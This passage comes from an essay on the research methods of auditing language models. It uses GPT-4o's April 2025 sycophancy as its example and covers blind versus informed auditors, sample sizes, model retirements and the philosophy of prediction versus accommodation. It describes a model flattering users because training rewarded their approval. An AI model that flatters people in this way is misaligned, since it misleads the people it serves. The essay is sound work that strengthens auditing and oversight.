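A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If *x* is the observed rate and *n* the number of incidents, the interval contains every possible true rate *p* that differs from *x* by at most 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The square root is the typical random error in the observed rate if *p* were the true rate. The ends of the interval are the two values of *p* that differ from *x* by exactly this limit.

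| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |

A method that fails most of the time could still succeed in four of five test cases. A method that succeeds in 16 of 20 very probably works more often than not, but its true miss rate could still be anywhere from one case in 12 to five in 12.

To measure tool uplift, researchers have to compare two such rates, which takes even more incidents. Suppose auditors with a tool succeed on four of five incidents, and similar auditors without it succeed on two of five others. If the tool made no difference and the six successes fell between the groups at random, the tool group would get at least four of them 26% of the time. With the same success rates but 20 incidents per group, the tool group would have 16 successes and the other group eight, and chance would give the tool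 group at least 16 only 1.1% of the time. A team with only five incidents could improve the comparison by having both kinds of auditor examine every incident, as long as a different person or a fresh copy of a model does each audit.

These calculations also assume that the incidents are independent draws from the kind of problem the team is interested in. Five cases of chatbots flattering people would provide much less evidence than five unrelated faults, because a tool that detects flattery once will probably detect it again.

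### What going back to an older version restores

An audit of an older checkpoint, such as "GPT-4o as of April 2025", could mean that an auditor examined the model and filed a dated finding before anyone published an explanation. It could also mean that an auditor obtains the old version today and examines it with present-day knowledge. Only the dated filing shows what someone found without knowing the explanation.

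An audit carried out today can use the old model, but the auditor already knows what went wrong. They ask for the April version rather than another update because OpenAI said it was the faulty one, and they write prompts about business plans because they know about the flattery. An auditor who is given the version and prompts by someone else still benefits from that person's hindsight. Using an old model also doesn't hide the explanation from a language model auditor trained in 2026.

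Radiologists have studied a similar situation for decades. After a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer, doctors can check earlier chest X-rays for signs of it in the place where the tumour grew. *Chest radiographs and the elusive lung cancer* identified 189 lung cancer patients over three months, of whom 58 had had an X-ray in the previous two years that radiologists reported as normal. When four chest radiologists reviewed those earlier X-rays, 27 of the 58 (47%) showed an abnormality in the region where the cancer later appeared. A Dutch study, *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (Quekel and colleagues, 1999), found that in about 19% of lung cancer patients, radiologists had missed a cancer that could be seen on the film in retrospect. The comparable figure from the first study is 14%, or 27 of all 189 patients.

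The four reviewers worked blind, but all 58 patients had lung cancer. Anyone who knew how the researchers had selected the films had a reason to look harder that the original radiologists lacked, even without knowing where the tumour was. The hospital trust took 38,049 chest X-rays in the same three months, and the researchers estimate that about one in 1,409 showed a visible cancer that had gone unreported. If a more suspicious radiologist caught every one of these but also raised a false alarm on 5% of the other films, about 70 people would be called back unnecessarily for each extra cancer found.

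So the X-rays often contained a visible sign of cancer. *Retrospective review of lung cancers diagnosed in annual rounds of CT screening* reports the same for more detailed scans. All the cancers visible in retrospect had been at stage I, the earliest, at the previous screening, so finding them sooner might have helped. But the 47% doesn't estimate how many cancers a careful radiologist would have reported at the time. Likewise, an auditor who finds flattery in an old version of GPT-4o has shown that it was there, but not that anyone would have picked it out from the model's other oddities.

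The choice of which old X-rays to examine can also depend on the diagnosis. In *Use of a Computer aided Detection*, two experienced radiologists checked each patient's earlier X-rays for the known tumour and kept every one on which it was visible in retrospect. An auditor who steps back through GPT-4o's updates until the flattery disappears does much the same. This is a good way to date the start of a problem, but the auditor has to know what the problem is beforehand.

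Testing a tool on films chosen this way can still be useful. Li, Engelmann and colleagues, in *Lung cancers missed on chest radiographs*, ran a commercial detection program on 34 X-rays with cancers that the original reports had not mentioned. They measured how many cancers the program marked and how many marks it put in the wrong place. A program like this has no access to the patient's later diagnosis. But every film contained a missed cancer, so the success rate measures how well the program finds missed cancers. A hospital would need to run it on ordinary films to learn how often it would help.

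### Auditing the versions that had no incident

Researchers auditing an old version should use earlier versions that caused no public trouble as controls, and audit them with the same prompts, tools and budget. For GPT-4o, the controls are the other four major updates since May 2024. If a tool reports that an excessive reward for pleasing users shaped both the April version and three earlier updates, the finding can't explain why April was different. A result that singles out April is better evidence, but still modest by itself, because picking one of the five updates at random would be right 20% of the time.

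The auditor should not know which version is which, and should not assume a version is healthy just because nobody complained about it. Tests by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, show why. He published a post about testing ChatGPT for sycophancy on 8 May 2025, six days after OpenAI's detailed account. OpenAI had already restored the previous version of GPT-4o, so he was presumably testing an older model with full knowledge of what had gone wrong in the newer one. He called the results "extremely weird" in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. Tangermann quotes him in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job* as saying that ChatGPT's sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might "have even over-corrected".

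Adler was an informed auditor who knew from the published explanation which behaviour to test. But nobody had published a reliable answer on whether the rollback had worked, so his result could not simply repeat what he had read. He also found a possible over-correction, which one would not expect from somebody who saw flattery everywhere because he was looking for it. Six months later, the New York Times reported that the March version had been sycophantic too, which fits his conclusion that the problem remained.

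Adler concluded that the chatbot was "far from fixed" and might also have become too disagreeable, which is so broad that almost any later discovery about it would seem to fit. A filed prediction that the restored version would praise at least 60 of 200 listed business plans, by contrast, could have turned out to be wrong. OpenAI had also withdrawn the April version, so Adler couldn't test it beside the restored one or show how much the rollback had helped.

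Tangermann's own tests later that month show how much ChatGPT's responses can vary from prompt to prompt. It called a business that peels other people's oranges "such a quirky and fun idea!" and cheered its founder for quitting a job to pursue it. When he proposed that people mail the coins in their piggy banks to a central office, it warned that postage could cost more than the coins were worth. A reporter who had tried only one of these ideas could have concluded that the flattery was gone or that it was as bad as ever, depending on the idea.

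### Which versions people could still use in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to programmers through its programming interface (API), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The API offers dated versions that do not change. By November 2026, OpenAI listed two dated versions of GPT-4o there, from August and November 2024, both due to shut down on 14 January 2027. It listed none from March or April 2025, so an outsider who wants to audit the version that caused the incident needs OpenAI's help.

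Model names can mislead researchers who have not checked the dates. The shutdown reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* can't have applied to every version of GPT-4o, because the two from 2024 were still running in November. The name "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI switched it to a newer one on 7 October 2026. A researcher who recorded only that name in September could not repeat the audit after the switch or prove which model it had covered.

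OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants such as those made for chat. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. The chat variants most resemble what ordinary users see in ChatGPT, where public incidents tend to happen, so researchers may have less time to study the versions they most need. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access after a shutdown, but doesn't promise to.

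Model retirements also reduce the number of models available as blind auditors. A blind auditor for the GPT-4o incident must date from before 24 April 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, would have been a good candidate, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives its retirement date as 19 February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, dated 14 April 2025, and o3, dated 16 April 2025, narrowly qualify. The company's schedule lists shutdown dates of 11 December 2026 for o3 and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1. After that, researchers will depend mainly on models whose weights they can download, such as DeepSeek-R1. Anyone planning this experiment with commercial auditors should run it before the shutdowns and save every transcript.

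Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of all models it has publicly released or uses heavily internally for at least as long as it exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote that this was more than other AI companies had done, but that practical access to old models remained unsolved. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

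Anthropic has so far made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to programmers on request. Anthropic doesn't promise the same for other models. Still, a company that has kept the weights could run an outsider's prompts on a retired version years later. For auditors to check that the replies came from the right version, the company would need to publish a hash of each model's weights at release, and someone trusted would need to inspect the files.

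To study how a model changed during training, an auditor needs the intermediate checkpoints, because the released weights don't show those changes. Anthropic's pledge doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints. The developers of OLMo 2 published theirs, along with the training data, and no company can retire copies that researchers have already downloaded.

Xiao and Aranguri have published the cause of the unplanned behaviour they found in OLMo 2, so it can no longer serve as a held-out case for anyone who has read their work. But the model surely has other unexplained behaviours that appeared between two checkpoints. A preparer could find 20 of them, establish each cause by retraining, and seal the results until blind auditors had submitted their findings. These would be ordinary quirks of a model that few people use, without the public harm that made GPT-4o worth studying. However, the auditors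 would have no news coverage to remember, and the grader would have an answer key based on experiments.

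## If the evidence is the same, why does it matter that the auditor knew the answer?

Xiao and Aranguri removed certain training pairs and retrained OLMo 2, which showed that those pairs had caused a behaviour in the model. Someone who has read their paper could repeat the experiment and should get much the same result, because the retrained model's behaviour doesn't depend on what the researcher has read. So blinding auditors or keeping incidents from them may seem a waste of effort. Philosophers of science have argued since the 19th century about the more general question of whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when somebody built the theory to fit it (accommodation).

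### The case that it makes no difference

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose removing the thumbs-up signal from GPT-4o's training makes most of its flattery disappear. That result is much more likely if the signal was a cause than if it wasn't. Both probabilities are about the model, so neither changes because the person running the experiment had read OpenAI's post.

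If an auditor's prior knowledge changed how strongly evidence supports a claim, two auditors could run the same experiment and get the same numbers, yet have different degrees of support for the same claim because only one of them had read the post. That seems absurd. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who thought that a theory's support should not depend on how a scientist arrived at it. Physicists also count old facts as evidence. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about, and this is among the strongest early evidence for the theory.

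The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes suggested that predictions impress people because those who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons to believe it, and those reasons make the theory more credible. A guess made without such reasons is no more credible for having come first. On this view, readers should judge an audit by its data and ignore what the auditor had read.

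### Maher's coin tosses

Maher (1988) answers with a thought experiment in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reads back the apparently random results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about one half in the first case and close to one in the second.

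Both people assert the same 100 results, and the same 99 have been confirmed. But the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we had put the chance that somebody could foresee coin tosses at one in a trillion, we would now be almost certain that the person who predicted them can. Reading back known results gives no such evidence. Maher accepts that the probability of a hypothesis depends only on the evidence, but counts the prediction itself as part of the evidence.

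He thinks chemists reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged the 62 known elements in a table in 1871 and described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical of such patterns, and someone had asked John Newlands, who presented an earlier one, whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. After two of Mendeleev's three elements were discovered, confidence in the third rose sharply. The increase from 62 known elements to 64 hardly explains that change, but the two correct predictions suggested that looking for patterns was a reliable method.

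The same reasoning applies to auditing methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method always finds the right cause, and otherwise its user is guessing among four causes. If a blind auditor uses it on one incident and succeeds, the chance that the method is reliable rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × ¼) = 31%. After three successes on unrelated incidents, it reaches 88%. An informed auditor would name the right cause each time whether or not the method is reliable, so after three successes the chance is still 10%.

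Maher notes that his conclusion fails in some conditions, such as when we already know how reliable the method is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another exception, found by Marc Lange. If the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, we trust both people about equally to continue the pattern, because we can see it ourselves. Who predicted the data matters much less when the data make a hypothesis convincing on their own.

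### Worrall and the data that built the theory

Worrall starts from the rule that data used to build a theory can't also count as evidence for it. A general theory often leaves details open. If its supporters choose those details to match the data, the completed theory will fit, but they could have matched different data just as easily. For example, a creationist can say that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. This version fits every fossil ever found, but only because its supporters chose the patterns to match the fossils.

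However, good scientists also fill in details from data. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, so a physicist shines the light through two slits, measures the spacing of the bands it forms and calculates the wavelength. The bands are good evidence for that value. Worrall therefore refines the rule to say that the bands support the value if light is a wave, but don't support the wave theory itself. Similarly, fossils give a creationist a reason to prefer one version of creationism, but don't give anyone a reason to become a creationist. The wave theory gains support when the calculated wavelength correctly predicts something else, such as the pattern from a single slit.

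A researcher who tries one layer of GPT-4o after another until a tool displays "excessive praise" has also used the answer to fill in a detail. The result supports looking at this layer if the tool can reveal causes, but gives no reason to think that it can. To test that, the researcher would have to fix the layer and try the tool on an incident that wasn't used to choose the layer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to finding the side effects of modifying a model. It builds hypotheses from the models' outputs, then tests whether they hold beyond the setting that suggested them.

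Worrall denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account, properly analysed, gives this order no scientifically significant role. If he is right, even a famous incident can test a tool, provided that its explanation didn't influence the tool's design or use. But this is hard to verify because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who already knows a result may tailor a theory to it without realising. Steele and Werndl (2018), in *Model-selection theory*, use a case from climate science to argue that the ban on using data twice is too crude.

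### Hitchcock and Sober on overfitting

Measurements contain random errors, so even a true theory shouldn't fit them perfectly. A theory that fits too closely probably matches some of the errors as well as the real pattern, so it will predict new measurements badly. This is called overfitting. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober use it to explain when a theory deserves more credit for predicting data than for fitting data already known.

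"Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" compares two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can't see their theories or how they built them, we have more reason to trust Penny's. An overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part of the data, and Annie's theory has not been tested on any data that she hadn't already used.

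If we can see the theories, we can check for overfitting directly. One measure, the Akaike information criterion, takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If a straight line with two parameters has a log probability of −30, its score is −32. A wavy curve with ten parameters might fit better, with a log probability of −25, but it would score −35, so we should expect the line to make better predictions. Who predicted what doesn't matter once we know these scores, or if Penny and Annie propose the same theory.

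An auditing method has adjustable parts too, such as the layer, the filter and the prompts. Readers can roughly allow for the number of attempts if researchers report every setting they tried. If researchers report only the final settings, readers are like people who can't see Penny's and Annie's theories, and they have good reason for distrust because the researchers knew the answer.

### Mayo and tests that could have failed

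Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, thinks the real issue is whether a test could have exposed a mistake. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and would have been very unlikely to fit so well if the hypothesis were false. She calls a test that meets this standard severe.

A dent in her own car shows how a hypothesis built from data can pass such a test. Someone had hit her 1976 Camaro, and a search near the scene found a car whose tail fin matched the dent. The police had its driver return and back into the Camaro again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and helped to confirm it, but a car that hadn't caused the dent would almost certainly not have fitted so well.

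Critics object that a hypothesis built from data is bound to fit the data. Mayo replies that they are confusing this with the claim that the hypothesis is bound to fit even if it is false. An accurate set of scales is bound to give some weight, but is very unlikely to give the wrong one. Her contrasting example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that cosmic catastrophes had struck the ancient world. When a culture that kept records hadn't mentioned them, he said that its people had collective amnesia. He would have said this whether or not they had forgotten anything. An auditor who finds no sign of sycophancy in GPT-4o's activations, and concludes that the sycophancy must be too diffuse for the tool to detect, is protecting a hypothesis in the same way.

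### Testing the explanation and testing the method

An audit report may claim that the published explanation is true or that the auditor's method can find explanations, and much of the disagreement disappears once we separate these two claims.

OpenAI's explanation existed before the auditor ran any experiments, so each new experiment tests a prediction of that explanation. But the auditor chose the prompts, the layer and when to stop while knowing what the method was supposed to find. A successful audit can therefore confirm a prediction of the explanation but be an accommodation for the method, meaning that the auditor's choices may have been fitted to the known answer.

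An auditor's prior knowledge has little effect on whether the explanation is true if the auditor tests it with an intervention, which means changing the suspected cause and measuring how the behaviour changes. For example, if the thumbs-up signal had nothing to do with a model's flattery, removing it would be unlikely to reduce the flattery much, whatever the auditor expected.

Prior knowledge can still do some harm. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation makes it less likely that somebody manipulated or fabricated the data. A scientist who has already committed to a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it, and so does an auditor who hopes to confirm OpenAI's account. The auditor might also try six ways of measuring flattery and report the most impressive result. Preregistration and a blind grader reduce both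 risks.

Without an intervention, the auditor has only ambiguous evidence to interpret, so prior knowledge matters more, even for the explanation. This is partly why Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers to verify causal claims by intervention.

### One imagined audit of GPT-4o

Suppose an auditor who has read the post of 2 May gets access to OpenAI's training system. Her activation tool displays the label "user approval" when the April version praises a bad business plan. She retrains the update several times, changing one thing each time, and gives each version the same 200 bad plans. A grader who doesn't know which version wrote which reply marks the replies that praise the plan, which gives a count for each version. The numbers are invented.

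| Version | Plans praised, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original April update | 120 |
| Retrained with no change | 116 |
| Retrained without the thumbs-up signal | 52 |
| Retrained without another reward signal of similar weight | 109 |
| Retrained without the fresher data | 118 |

This is strong evidence that the thumbs-up signal contributed to the flattery. Neither retraining alone nor removing a different signal changed much, so it's unlikely that just any large change to the rewards would have had the same effect. It doesn't matter that the auditor expected this result, because if the version without the thumbs-up signal had praised 115 plans, that would have counted against OpenAI's explanation.

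The audit leaves other parts of the explanation open. The model still praised 52 plans without the thumbs-up signal, so something else contributes to the flattery. OpenAI also believed that the April changes had weakened an older reward signal that limited sycophancy. To test this, the auditor would have to keep the thumbs-up signal, strengthen the older signal and see whether the flattery fell.

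The same audit provides almost no evidence about whether her tool can find causes. She would have removed the thumbs-up signal even if the tool had displayed "recipe instructions", because she had read about the signal in the post. To test the tool, she could give it to a blind auditor who has to choose one of the changes before seeing any of the retrained models. If the auditor chose the thumbs-up signal, that would be modest evidence for the tool. The evidence would be much stronger if auditors with the tool also succeeded on several other incidents, and did so more often than auditors without it.

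### What informed audits are good for

An informed audit is a sensible way to develop a tool. A researcher who knows that GPT-4o flattered people can see within minutes whether a new filter hides the relevant labels or a prompt fails to provoke the behaviour. A blind auditor who found nothing couldn't tell whether the tool had failed or the model didn't have the problem. An informed audit can also serve as a positive control, a check that a tool registers a known effect. In the imagined audit, the auditor could run her tool on all five versions. If the "user approval" label were strong in the four versions that flatter and weak in the one that mostly doesn't, the tool would be responding to something connected with the flattery. That wouldn't show that a blind auditor would notice the label among hundreds of others. But if the label were equally strong in all five, it couldn't explain the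 difference between them, however relevant it sounded.

Informed audits can also give a rough upper limit on how well blind auditors would do. An informed auditor has everything that an equally skilled blind auditor has, plus the answer, so if informed auditors can't demonstrate the cause, blind ones probably can't either. Because an informed auditor can always name the cause, the grader should give no credit for that and count only audits whose evidence would convince someone who had never heard the explanation. If informed auditors meet this standard in six of 20 incidents, the observed limit is 30%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 15% to 52%, so the method might still work about half the time.

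This limit isn't strict, because a lead can distract an auditor, as the conversation summaries sometimes did in AuditBench. An informed auditor may spend the whole budget on thumbs-up ratings and miss evidence that a blind auditor would have come across.

### Why failure counts for more than success

Knowing the answer makes an audit easier, so we learn more when an informed auditor fails than when one succeeds. Suppose an informed auditor appears to confirm the cause 95% of the time with a method that works, and 80% of the time with one that doesn't, because the auditor reads the known answer into that method's output. If we start by giving the method a 50% chance of working, a success raises that chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) = 54%, while a failure lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20%.

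This reasoning assumes that the published explanation is right. If it is wrong, a good method should fail to confirm it. An auditor who found on 29 April 2025 that the "vibe" instruction had no effect on GPT-4o's flattery would have correctly contradicted the explanation circulating at the time.

A modest chance that the published explanation is wrong can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that chance is 30%, and that a working method fails to confirm a correct explanation 5% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time. A working method then fails in 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 90% = 30.5% of audits. A useless method still fails in only 20%, because the auditor reads the published answer into its output whether or not that answer is true. A failure therefore raises the chance that the method works from 50% to 60%. With these figures, failure counts in the method's favour whenever the explanation has more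 than about an 18% chance of being wrong. A chance of that size is plausible, since OpenAI called its account of GPT-4o an early assessment.

The inference can also fail when the explanation is right. The auditor's comparison version may have the same fault, as the March version of GPT-4o reportedly did. The auditor may be inexperienced with the tool, or may have too small a budget to detect a weak effect. If the tool is better suited to finding secret words than to tracing the effects of a reward signal, the failure is evidence only against using it for this kind of problem.

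Before counting a failure against a method, researchers should check the explanation without using that method, preferably by retraining the model without the suspected cause. They should also confirm that the behaviour differs between the versions being compared, and that the same auditor can use the method to find a planted behaviour of similar strength. If the auditor finds the planted behaviour but still finds nothing in GPT-4o, the failure is much more likely to be due to the method.
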